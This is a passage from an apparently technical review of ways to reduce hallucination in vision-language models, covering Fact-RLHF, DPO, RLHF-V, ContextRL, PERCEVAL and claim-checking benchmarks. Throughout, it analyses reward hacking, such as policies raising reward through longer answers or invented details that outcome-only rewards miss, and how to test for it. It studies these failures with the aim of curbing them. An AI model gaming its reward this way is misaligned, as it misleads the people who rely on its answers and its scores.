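| Fact-RLHF | 13 billion parameters | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Plain RLHF made the answers more helpful on LLaVA-Bench, especially with the larger reward model, but left the MMHal-Bench rating at 1.8. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to raise its score by writing longer answers instead of more faithful ones. Fact-RLHF kept the gain in helpfulness and raised the rating to 2.1. It also recovered most of what plain RLHF had lost on MMBench, the test of general ability.

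The rise of 0.3 is the main evidence for the method, but it is weak evidence. It comes from 96 questions, without repeated runs, and the rating mixes faithfulness with informativeness. The share of answers with a hallucination was 67% for the fine-tuned model and 68% after Fact-RLHF. Compared with the fine-tuned model, the rating rose by 1.0 on questions that compare objects but fell by 0.25 on questions about objects absent from the picture, even though captions should help there. With only 12 questions of each type, neither difference means much on its own.

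A larger problem is that Fact-RLHF added captions and rationales, a bonus for correct options, and deductions for length and incompleteness all at once. If plain RLHF failed because the policy wrote longer answers, the length deduction alone might account for the improvement. Sun and colleagues did not publish the two runs that would separate these explanations, one with captions and no symbolic rewards and one with symbolic rewards and no captions. They also don't report the reward model's accuracy with and without facts, which would have tested the idea more directly. One indirect result is discouraging, since filtering LLaVA's fine-tuning data with the factually augmented reward model barely changed the scores.

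F1 on POPE fell from 82.7 to 81.5, fairly clearly because the Fact-RLHF model answered yes less often and so missed more of the objects that were there. It answered yes to 41.8% of the questions about whether an object was present, compared with 47.1% for the fine-tuned model, when the correct share is half. Accuracy averaged over POPE's three versions hardly moved, from 83.1% to 82.9%. Plain RLHF with the same human labels had left F1 unchanged, so the drop in yes answers probably came from the captions or the symbolic rewards.

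### Details that captions leave out

Captions could produce such caution by omitting details. Suppose a policy correctly mentions a clock that appears in none of the five captions. If the reward model treats the clock as invented, the policy will learn to leave out true details. If the reward model accepts the clock, it will also accept an invented one. It could look for the clock in the image, but that would bring back the weakness that led Sun and colleagues to add captions.

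Their reward model has no explicit rule for such cases and has to learn one from the labels. The annotators judged answers from the picture, so they will sometimes have preferred an answer with a true detail that no caption mentions, and the reward model should learn some leniency toward such details. But many errors involve details that captions seldom include. In one of the examples that Sun and colleagues wrote for the annotators, the decisive error was the position of a cat's front paws, which one answer placed under its chest when they were in front of it. Five captions about a cat on a couch are unlikely to help detect this error.

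Later work gives the reward model a rule for such omissions. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write long image captions, includes a baseline judge that scores a whole caption from 0 to 10 using a reference caption. The judge's prompt describes the reference as possibly incomplete or mistaken and forbids deductions for correct details that the reference lacks. The judge must also check any detail in the reference against the image before giving credit for it, and penalise hedging where the image is clear. These instructions cover both omissions and mistakes in the reference, but how well the judge follows them still depends on how well it can interpret the image.

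*VCap* (2026) uses a frozen reward model that takes the image, a reference caption and the policy's caption, and gives separate scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality. The correctness score drops only when a claim conflicts with the reference and the image confirms the conflict. The policy therefore loses no correctness points for mentioning a real clock that the reference omits. It also loses none for inventing a clock, unless something in the reference contradicts it, so the protection against hallucination depends on how complete the reference is.

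Separate scores also matter because a policy can make its captions more complete but less correct by writing more. According to *CCCaption* (2026), which also combines a completeness reward with a correctness reward, earlier reinforcement learning for captioning led to overly long descriptions and severe hallucinations.

### Comparing text with text

Captions also let the reward model judge answers without using the image. If it can order most pairs by checking each answer against the captions, training will do little to teach it anything harder. It would then be useful mainly where the captions are informative.

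Reward models rely on textual shortcuts even without captions. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate reward model, based on the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2, on each of three preference datasets. On new pairs from the same dataset, the models chose the better answer 91.4% of the time on average. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The models had apparently learned what preferred answers in each dataset look like as text.

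In one of the datasets, POVID, the worse answers are correct answers with hallucinations inserted, and the insertions often add description that the question did not ask for. A reward model can therefore learn to mark down irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID's own test pairs but as low as 47.8%, below chance, on pairs from another dataset. Models trained on each of the three datasets averaged 68.1% on pairs from the other datasets.

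Li, Wen and colleagues also split these outside pairs by whether a text-only reward model got them right. Reward models that had images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. To address this, the researchers used the text-only model during training to identify pairs that text alone cannot settle and gave those pairs more weight. This raised average accuracy on outside pairs from 68.1% to 78.5%.

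These results give reasons both for and against factual augmentation. A caption is evidence about the particular image, so a reward model that compares an answer with it is more useful than one that judges by style. Captions may also draw the model away from stylistic shortcuts by offering a more reliable textual one. But the results also suggest that the reward model would rely too heavily on the captions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports an experiment in which ten models followed the text when it disagreed with the image, and corrupted text sharply lowered accuracy. A reward model with the same bias would pass errors in the captions on to the policy during training. Sun and colleagues could have measured this risk by removing the image from their augmented reward model's input, or by giving it captions from a different image, and seeing how its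 choices changed.

### Where the reference text comes from

Fact-RLHF needs images that people have already described. Sun and colleagues had these because their questions came from well-annotated collections, but most images and videos have no such annotations, and careful descriptions take longer to write for videos. Video researchers therefore tried having a model write the descriptions.

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, used one fine-tuned video model to answer each question twice, describe the video in detail, and then judge which answer was better using the description. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 of these judgments and used PPO to train the policy against it. The reward model receives only the video, the question and the answer, so the description affects only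 the labels. Sun and colleagues instead kept the human labels unchanged and gave the facts to the reward model.

Unlike Sun and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues tested the added text separately. They used a benchmark that rates a model's answers about videos on several qualities.

| Training | Correctness | Detail | Grasp of the order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.28 |
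| Reinforcement learning, judge without a description | 3.26 | 3.11 | 2.78 |
| Judge with one description of the video | 3.44 | 3.20 | 2.97 |
| Judge with descriptions of three segments | 3.63 | 3.25 | 3.23 |

The correctness rating rose by 0.84 in total, and 0.37 of that came with the descriptions. The gain from the descriptions is somewhat surprising, because the model that needed help also wrote them. Ahn and colleagues suggest that describing short segments one at a time captures details that a single pass over the video misses. The model might also describe a scene more accurately when it doesn't have to justify an answer.

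Self-written descriptions are only as reliable as the model that writes them. In one of Ahn and colleagues' examples, a man lifts weights of 90 to 101 kg, and the judge must choose between an answer in which he fails at 100 kg and one in which he succeeds throughout. It chooses correctly, but its explanation repeats the description almost word for word. Had the description included a failed lift, the judge would very likely have chosen the other answer. *ISR-DPO* (2024) tries to improve such descriptions over several rounds of training. In each round, the current model rewrites its previous description before it judges.

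In another video project, *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024), a language model scores answers using a detailed caption in place of the video. Its scores agreed well with those of GPT-4V, which can take images as input, and training on them improved the policy's answers to questions about videos. Because the scoring compares only text, the method can work only as well as the captions cover what the questions ask about.

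### Full solutions as reference text

For questions with a definite answer, a reward model can check the final answer by rule, as Sun and colleagues did with their +2 for a correct option. But a policy can reach the right option through a false account of the image. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward for the outcome alone cannot separate sound reasoning from a lucky guess with invented steps. The remedies they list for multimodal models include ContextRL, which gives the reward model a full reference solution, and RuCL, which scores answers against rubrics (lists of explicit criteria).

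In an example from *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model had to count the horses in a pasture. It correctly answered four, but it had missed a pale pony on the far left and invented a pink horse partly hidden by a fence. A rule that checks only the number would give this answer full reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the hacking of evidence as a separate category from the hacking of decisions.

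Lu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with the 32-billion-parameter version as the reward model. The policy writes eight answers to each question and the reward model marks each as right or wrong. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compares each answer with the rest of its group, using

A = (R − μ) / s,

where R is the answer's reward and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Answers with positive A become more likely. Suppose three of the eight answers get the number right, one of them with an invented horse. If the reward model checks only the number, the mean is 0.375 and all three have A = +1.29, so training reinforces the invented horse as strongly as the two honest counts. If the reward model notices the invention, the mean falls to 0.25, the honest counts have A = +1.73 and the answer with the invented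 horse has A = −0.58.

Lu and colleagues counted about 8.9% of the policy's answers in one pass through the training data as having the right result but faulty reasoning. They collected 30,000 such answers and had reward models judge them with different amounts of reference text. The table gives the share that each model marked as wrong.

| Reference text | 32-billion-parameter model | 235-billion-parameter model |
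|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 51.3% |
| Final answer only | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| Full solution | 82.0% | 82.1% |

The final answer adds little because every answer in the test already matches it, but the full solution helps a lot and nearly closes the gap between the two models. This supports Sun and colleagues' hope that written facts could make up for a reward model's limited abilities.

However, the test probably exaggerates the size of the effect. Lu and colleagues built it from answers that their reward model had rejected when shown the full solution, keeping only those that the larger model also rejected. A person who checked 1,000 of these answers found real errors in 95.8%, so the labels are good, but the selection leaves out faulty answers that the solution would not have helped to catch. The test also contains no sound answers, so a reward model that marked everything wrong would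 score 100%. The test therefore cannot show whether reference text makes a reward model reject correct reasoning that differs from the reference, an error similar to the one with the omitted clock.

The effect on the trained policy is a fairer measure, and Lu and colleagues did test the reference text's effect on the policy by itself. Replacing the full solution with the final answer lowered the policy's average score on eight benchmarks from 66.7 to 64.7. The largest drop was in reasoning, from 64.5 to 58.2 on We-Math, a set of visual math problems. The score on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucination, fell only from 64.2 to 63.1.

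ContextRL also shows that a model can write the reference solutions. Lu and colleagues started with about 250,000 questions with known final answers and discarded those that the policy always got right. For the rest, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote several solutions and chose the best of those that reached the known answer. They suspect that some of the 29,000 resulting solutions are poor. A model trained to imitate them did worse than ContextRL, averaging 62.1 against 65.2 on perception benchmarks and 57.9 against 62.4 on reasoning. Part of that gap comes from reinforcement learning itself, since GRPO with ordinary rewards also beat imitation. But an imperfect solution does less harm as a reference for the reward model, because the policy does not have to reproduce its mistakes.

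This way of producing reference text depends on knowing the final answer, which lets the researchers discard solutions that get it wrong. A request to describe a photograph has no final answer, so a model-written reference for it can't be checked in the same way.

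## The case for learning from preferences without a reward model

Captions, fixed rules and reference solutions all help a reward model judge answers when it may not interpret the image well enough on its own. Advocates of direct preference optimization (DPO) prefer to train without a reward model. In their view, people's comparisons already contain the information needed for training, and a policy trained directly on them has no separate score to exploit.

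DPO comes from work on text-only models. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that it can optimize the same objective as RLHF. According to Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, most projects that train vision-language models on preferences to reduce hallucination now use DPO, and only a few use PPO.

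### How the reward model drops out

For a given image and question, PPO looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

over the policy's own answers y, where π₀ is the starting model. PPO approaches the maximum by trial and error, but there is an exact formula for the best policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the starting model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. To see that no policy does better, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

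β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by using the formula in reverse, to express the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z.

The loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) between the preferred answer and the other one. Both answers respond to the same image and question, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. With the policy in training in place of π*, the loss for a pair is

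loss = −log σ(β · m), with m = log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)].

Zhang and colleagues modified this loss for MM-RLHF by replacing β with a variable s. The original loss requires only the policy and the starting model. The policy also acts as its own reward model, since it implicitly assigns an answer the reward β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

### One pair worked through

In the blurred café sign example, people prefer "the sign is too blurred to read" to an invented name, but the starting model is more likely to write the name. The table gives hypothetical log-probabilities for the two answers.

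| | Admission of uncertainty (preferred) | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −12 | −10 |
| Policy partway through training | −11 | −13 |
| Change | +1 | −3 |

The starting model is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to write the invented name as the admission. Partway through training, the policy has reversed that ratio. The log-probability of the admission has risen by 1 and that of the invented name has fallen by 3, so the margin m is 1 − (−3) = 4. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the loss has fallen from −log σ(0) ≈ 0.69 to −log σ(0.4) ≈ 0.51. With β = 0.5, it has fallen to −log σ(2) ≈ 0.13.

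Each training step moves the parameters along

β · σ(−β · m) · [∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻)].

The factor σ(−β · m) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns to order the pair correctly. In this example it is 0.40 at β = 0.1 and 0.12 at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that without such a weight the model can degenerate. The term with the minus sign makes the invented name less likely, so DPO provides the negative feedback that fine-tuning lacks. The need for negative feedback is therefore as good a reason to use DPO as to use PPO.

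However, the loss depends only on the margin. If the log-probabilities had moved to −13 and −15 instead, m would still be 4, although the policy would admit uncertainty less often than at the start. The lost probability would have gone to answers that were not in the comparison. Yang and colleagues found that preferred answers became less likely during training and that this hurt performance, so they added a term to the loss to prevent it.

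### What DPO saves, and what it leaves unsolved

DPO takes less memory than reinforcement learning with a reward model. To fit LLaVA-RLHF's four models on one GPU, Sun and colleagues trained only small sets of added weights. DPO needs only the policy and the starting model. Because the preference pairs are fixed, a single pass before training can compute all the starting model's log-probabilities.

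The gradient is also exact. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, lists this among the main advantages over RLHF, which estimates its gradient from sampled answers. However, the gradient is exact only for the available pairs, and a small set of pairs is still a noisy sample of what people prefer.

DPO resembles ordinary supervised training, with no need to generate answers during training and few settings to tune. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on summarising forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. These were text models of at most 6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues, who use DPO themselves, acknowledge that DPO has not yet matched PPO.

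Preference training without a reward model can still lead to reward hacking. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisation models with DPO and two similar methods at seven strengths of the KL penalty. As the policy moved further from the starting model, the summaries improved and then got worse, as they do in RLHF. With a weak penalty, quality often peaked after a quarter of the data. The smaller the model, the more closely its implied reward tracked the length of the answer, a familiar shortcut. The researchers attribute these failures to the loss, because many different policies can fit the same preference pairs.

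### Pairs that the policy would not write

DPO's advocates concede that its training pairs don't reflect the policy's current outputs. Other models wrote the answers in most preference datasets, and even the policy's own answers become outdated as it changes. Amirloo and colleagues call this mismatch a disadvantage of the method.

Yang and colleagues argue that direct preference optimization (DPO) can almost stop learning. Suppose the starting model gives a short corrected answer a log-probability of −80, and training raises this to −30 while the rejected answer's log-probability stays the same. The margin m, which is how much more the corrected answer's log-probability has risen than the rejected answer's, is then 50. At β = 0.1, the factor σ(−β · m) that scales the pair's gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.007, so the pair has almost no further influence. Yet the policy would still write the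 corrected answer only about once in ten trillion attempts.

They tested this on 200 answers that GPT-4V had substantially corrected. Ordinary DPO barely changed the probability of the corrected answers. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the corrections before running DPO, so that the model could plausibly write them. On AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with detailed object labels, the share of answers with a hallucination changed as follows.

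| Training on 4,800 examples | Answers with a hallucination | Labelled objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| DPO without the added step | 22.6% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections only | 23.2% | 52.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% |

Combining the two steps worked much better than either alone, though the model also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images. The fine-tuning result is somewhat at odds with the theory that imitation teaches guessing, because imitating a stronger model's corrections reduced hallucination by a third. The corrections changed the model's own answers as little as possible, which may have kept them within its abilities.

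Without a reward model, results depend heavily on how researchers build the preference pairs. Yang and colleagues object to the errors POVID inserts because a policy gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it was not making. RLAIF-V has the policy write both answers and a stronger model choose between them, so a hallucination that appears in both goes uncorrected.

Amirloo and colleagues hid most of the image from LLaVA-1.6 and used its guesses as the rejected answers, which requires no annotator. Training on 5,000 preference pairs built this way raised the model's POPE score from 86.4 to 88.8. On a version of MMHal-Bench whose judge is given the image, the model's rating was 2.71, about the same as the original 2.75. The rating reached 2.99 when the model produced new guesses throughout training.

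Studies also differ on which pairs deserve the most weight. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) found in *DA-DPO* that vision-language models overfit to pairs whose answers are easy to tell apart, which hinders the suppression of finer hallucinations, so they gave hard pairs more weight. MM-RLHF's scaling instead favoured pairs that its reward model clearly separated. Both groups report gains. A pair can be hard because the error is subtle or because the label is wrong, and the better weighting may depend on which is more common in the data.

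### The objection to ranking whole answers

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, CVPR 2024) objects to the preference labels themselves. Useful answers about images tend to be long, and long answers usually mix true and false claims. In the paper's example, a clock tower shows 15:26, but one description gives the time as 11:50 and another as about 11:20, and each also makes errors about the surroundings. Annotators often cannot agree on which description is better, and even a clear choice would not give the policy the correct time.

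A ranking also doesn't show which words made people prefer an answer. Yu and colleagues divide the difference between two answers into the behaviour people actually prefer, shallow features that happen to accompany it (such as certain favourite words), and random variation in phrasing. Learning the shallow features can lead to reward hacking, and the random variation increases the amount of data the policy needs. Removing the reward model solves neither problem, because DPO on ranked pairs uses the same labels.

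Yu and colleagues instead have annotators correct the false parts of an answer and leave the rest alone. The corrected answer becomes y⁺ and the original y⁻. They collected about 1,400 such pairs from answers by Muffin, their vision-language model. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

They also changed DPO so that corrected words count for more. In ordinary DPO, an answer's log-probability is the sum over its tokens. Yu and colleagues multiply the tokens in corrected segments by γ = 5 and divide the total by

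N = (unchanged tokens) + γ · (corrected tokens).

In an 80-token answer with 8 corrected tokens, N is 72 + 40 = 112, so the corrected tokens carry 36% of the weight instead of 10%.

### RLHF-V compared with LLaVA-RLHF

Yu and colleagues report that their 1,400 corrections reduced the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8%, a better result than LLaVA-RLHF achieved with 10,000 comparisons. The figure covers only hallucinated objects and is based on human annotators' judgments of answers to 146 questions.

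| Model | Answers with a hallucinated object | Answers with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| Muffin, fine-tuned on VQA-v2 only | 34.3% | 65.1% |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| RLHF-V | 21.9% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 37.7% | 72.6% |

Hallucinations of any kind fell by 26% in relative terms. Half of that reduction came from fine-tuning on VQA-v2, but the corrections seem to account for the whole improvement on objects. Putting extra weight on the corrected words added little, as the gap between 57.5% and 55.5% is only about three answers. This makes sense because the two answers in a pair share most of their text, and ordinary DPO already gets most of its signal from the parts that differ.

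The two systems also differ in much more than their labels.

| | LLaVA-RLHF | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Vicuna 1.5, 13 billion parameters | Vicuna 1.0, 13 billion parameters |
| Image encoder | CLIP, 336 × 336 pixels | BEiT-3, 448 × 448 pixels |
| Fine-tuning data | LLaVA conversations, VQA-v2, A-OKVQA, Flickr30k | Muffin's own instruction data, then VQA-v2 |
| Human labels | 10,000 rankings | About 1,400 corrected answers |
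| Algorithm | PPO with a factually augmented reward model | DPO with extra weight on corrections |

The comparison therefore cannot show that corrections are better than rankings. The results are also more mixed on helpfulness, where GPT-4 rated LLaVA-RLHF's answers to complex reasoning questions at 111.4 on LLaVA-Bench, against 91.6 for RLHF-V's.

In a closer test, Yu and colleagues kept the same training setup but replaced their corrections with 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's rankings. Training on 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as training on all the rankings. This is better evidence, but the corrections were edits to Muffin's own answers, while a LLaVA model wrote the ranked answers. Some of the advantage may come from training Muffin on its own answers, not from the corrections themselves. Consistent with this, training LLaVA on the corrections reduced its hallucination rate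 by only 5.9%.

Amirloo and colleagues later trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 with DPO on an expanded RLHF-V dataset of 5,700 pairs. Its rating on the version of MMHal-Bench whose judge can see the images improved from 2.75 to 3.26, but its score for helpfulness in open conversation fell from 80.9 to 70.6, and it mentioned fewer of the objects in the pictures. Training instead on 80,000 pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4V raised helpfulness to about 90.6 but improved the hallucination rating only to 2.99. It seems that a model trained on corrections like those in RLHF-V mainly learns to avoid errors, while one trained on rankings is also rewarded for saying more.

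### Scoring answers that nobody has labelled

Defenders of reward models reply that DPO can learn only from the pairs people have compared, while a reward model can score any new answer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that a reward model can learn general preferences, apply them to unfamiliar data and smooth out noise in the labels.

A DPO policy can in principle also score new answers, using its implied reward. But Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that, on text, this reward fits the training pairs about as well as a separate reward model but generalises less well, especially when the new data differ from the training data. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences about text, the implied reward of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored 55.4 on average,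 compared with 70.0 for the strongest separate reward model of that size. The two models had different training data, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

A poor implied reward does not necessarily mean a poor policy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats the two as related but distinct. In 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between how accurately DPO's implied reward ordered pairs and how good the policy's summaries were. In the original DPO experiments, DPO also did better than PPO on news articles, which neither had trained on, although PPO had used additional unlabelled posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

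The reply also depends on the reward model scoring new answers correctly. This is its weak point for images. Zhang and colleagues found that pairs ranked by reward models helped LLaVA-OneVision far less than human-annotated pairs did. A compromise is to have the policy generate new answers during training, have a stronger model rank them, and apply DPO to the resulting pairs. Amirloo and colleagues did this with the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 as the judge. This keeps the pairs up to date without training a reward model, but it requires a judge with better visual perception than the policy, which Amirloo and colleagues note is not always available.

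## The case for rewards that check claims against the image

Reward models and DPO both learn from records of which answer people preferred. A view that became prominent in 2025 and 2026 is that this is the wrong signal for removing hallucinations. People can reasonably disagree about which of two descriptions of a street is better, but whether a truck is parked there is a question of fact. On this view, training should check each claim in an answer against the image and base the reward on the result.

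### Why claims about images can be checked

Min and colleagues argue that many steps in reasoning about an image are easier to check than steps in other kinds of reasoning. A process reward model judges the steps of an answer as well as its result, but labels for individual steps are expensive, and sometimes nobody can tell whether a step is sound until later steps show where it leads. Many steps in visual reasoning simply assert that an object is present, that it is red, or that it is to the left of something else, and a checker can compare each of these claims directly with the image.

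This assumes that people who look at the same picture will agree about such claims, and mostly they do. In *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators judged claims one at a time. Their agreement on images was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. LLaVA-RLHF's annotators agreed on roughly 65% of their comparisons, which would be only about 0.3 on the same scale. *OmniHallu* still dropped 24.3% of its samples, across images, video and audio, because the annotators did not all agree. But a sample contains about four claims and one dispute removes it, so disagreement over one claim in fifteen would be enough to produce that figure.

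Some factual errors are hard to see. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers 20 seconds to decide whether a text matched an image, with five people judging each item. Nearly everyone rejects a "clear and cloudless" sky when the picture shows clouds, but few notice when a text wrongly calls a boat wooden. Of the 1,829 false items sorted into obvious and elusive, 39% were elusive, meaning that most volunteers missed the error or needed a long time to find it. This is a reason to check claims against the image, since preference labels from hurried annotators will not penalise errors that the annotators miss. But a checker cannot catch the error about the boat either if the picture does not show what the boat is made of.

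### How PERCEVAL penalises particular words

Min and colleagues' checker is called PERCEVAL. To build its training data, they had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answer questions that mostly required finding a particular object in a large image, so the data contained mistakes a model had actually made. They then used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than people to mark the claims in each answer that the image contradicted, and fine-tuned PERCEVAL to reproduce these checks.

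PERCEVAL then takes part in training with GRPO:

1. GRPO compares the policy's answers to a question by their final results and gives each one an advantage A, which is the same for every token of the answer.
2. PERCEVAL receives the image, the question and the answer, goes through the claims, and either reports that the answer is correct or lists the exact wording of the false claims.
3. A program finds that wording in the answer and sets m = 1 for its tokens and m = 0 for all the others.
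4. The advantage of each token becomes A′ = A − α · m · |A|, with α = 0.1.

Under a reward for the number alone, the answer that counted four horses correctly but invented a pink one had an advantage of A = +1.29. PERCEVAL would lower the advantage of the words about the pink horse to +1.16 and leave the other words at +1.29. In an answer with the wrong number, it would lower the advantage of a false claim from −0.77 to −0.85.

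The penalty is therefore weaker than it first appears. Training still makes the invented horse more likely, though a tenth less strongly than the words around it. Even at α = 1, the horse's advantage would be zero, not negative. The penalty also vanishes when all the answers to a question are right or all are wrong, because A is then zero. Since A comes from the final result, the method needs questions with known answers, which excludes the open-ended descriptions where hallucination is most troublesome.

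### PERCEVAL's results

Min and colleagues trained policies with 3 and 7 billion parameters, pairing each with a PERCEVAL of the same size. They used PERCEVAL only on perception questions and ordinary GRPO on the rest.

| Benchmark (% correct) | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with PERCEVAL | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with PERCEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V*, small objects in large images | 80.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| RealWorldQA, everyday scenes | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
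| BLINK, basic visual skills | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| MathVision, problems with figures | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| ChartQA, reading charts | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Most scores rose, including those for mathematics, where PERCEVAL played no part in training. Min and colleagues conclude that better perception carries over to reasoning. The gains are small, though. On V*, which has 191 images, GRPO alone raised the smaller model's score from 60.7% to 80.1%, and adding PERCEVAL produced six more correct answers. All of these benchmarks measure whether the final answer is right, and none counts false claims in the text.

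Too strong a penalty can hurt performance. On V*, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.7% with α = 0.03 and 83.3% with α = 0.1, but 78.5% with α = 0.3, which is worse than with no penalty. Min and colleagues attribute the drop to a strong penalty also suppressing harmless words in each flagged phrase, such as articles and prepositions. Another possible cause is that PERCEVAL sometimes flags true claims.

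Min and colleagues test for reward hacking by tracking the share of answers that PERCEVAL flags during training. The share fell at first and then levelled off. They take this as evidence against significant hacking, because a policy that was learning to exploit PERCEVAL's errors would have driven the share down further. The test is weak because it relies on PERCEVAL's own flags. If the policy had replaced hallucinations that PERCEVAL catches with ones that it misses, the curve could look the same, and a policy that kept becoming more truthful would also drive the share down. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* uses a separate standard of correctness to identify cases where a higher reward goes with worse behaviour. Here that would mean having people count the false claims in answers from early and late in training.

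There is better evidence that the flags are informative. Min and colleagues also used PERCEVAL after training, cutting an answer off just before the first flagged claim and letting the 3-billion-parameter policy continue from there. With up to 16 such rewrites, the policy scored 89.5% on V*, compared with 85.9% when it took the most common of 16 separate answers. The rewrites would hardly help if PERCEVAL flagged claims at random.

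### HalluScope's reward for the checker

*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train checkers with 4 and 8 billion parameters that mark the false phrases in an answer, classify each error and explain it. The reward trains these checkers, not the model that answers the questions.

For locating errors, the detector's reward is the product of two scores:

detection reward = content × count, where count = e^(−(n − m)²/m).

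The content score measures how closely the detector's marked phrases overlap the labelled ones, averaged over the labelled phrases. Alone, it would not penalize a detector for marking far too many phrases. In the count score, n is the number of phrases the detector marked and m is the number in the labels.

| What the detector marks | Content | Count | Product | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
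| The four false phrases, with slightly wrong boundaries | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| The same four and two true phrases | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Four true phrases | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

An average gives half marks for guessing the number of errors, while the product gives none. Jin and colleagues tested both versions on MHALO, a benchmark of 2,000 answers with marked hallucinations. The product had an F1 of 64.0 and the average 62.7. On a stricter measure of overlap, the product scored 57.6 and the average 57.4. For naming the type of error, averaged over types, the average was slightly ahead, with 52.0 against 51.7. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. The detector had already learned from labelled examples before reinforcement learning, so it probably rarely produced answers like the one in the last row, where the two rewards differ most.

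Training as a whole helped much more, raising the 8-billion-parameter detector's F1 on MHALO from 36.9 to 64.0, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 59.3. The trained model still detected some kinds of error poorly. Its F1 for calculation errors was 15.8, compared with 63.7 for GPT-5, and it never correctly identified an answer based on a misunderstanding of the question.

Jin and colleagues also passed the detector's explanations to an answering model and asked it to try again. After four rounds, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy had risen from 68.8% to 81.2%. However, just telling the model that its answer was wrong raised accuracy to 76.8%, so the explanations account for only about a third of the gain. The results on AMBER, the benchmark with detailed object labels, are more convincing for LLaVA-1.5. The share of its answers with a hallucination fell from 33.3% to 20.5%, and it mentioned as many of the labelled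 objects as before. Qwen3-VL-8B's share fell only slightly, from 54.2% to 52.9%.

### How accurate claim checkers are

Yang, Li and colleagues built OmniHallu's benchmark to measure this. It has 10,000 samples, half of them about images, with human-verified labels for individual claims. The samples include both descriptions of existing media and media generated from text.

Their own checker splits a text into claims with GPT-4.1. For images, an object detector looks for the objects mentioned, and three vision-language models vote on attributes, relations and events. GPT-5.2 then uses this evidence to classify each claim as true or false. On image descriptions, the checker caught 81% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. The average of its F1 scores for false and true claims was 83.0 on image descriptions, compared with 77.1 on video and 74.1 on audio.

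Splitting the text into claims matters most. When the checker judged each answer as a whole, its score on image descriptions fell by 7.9 points, which supports checking individual claims. The elaborate pipeline adds less on images. With GPT-4.1 giving the verdict, it scored 78.4, slightly below the 78.9 of UNIHD, an older pipeline that used the same model, so its lead on images comes from using a stronger model.

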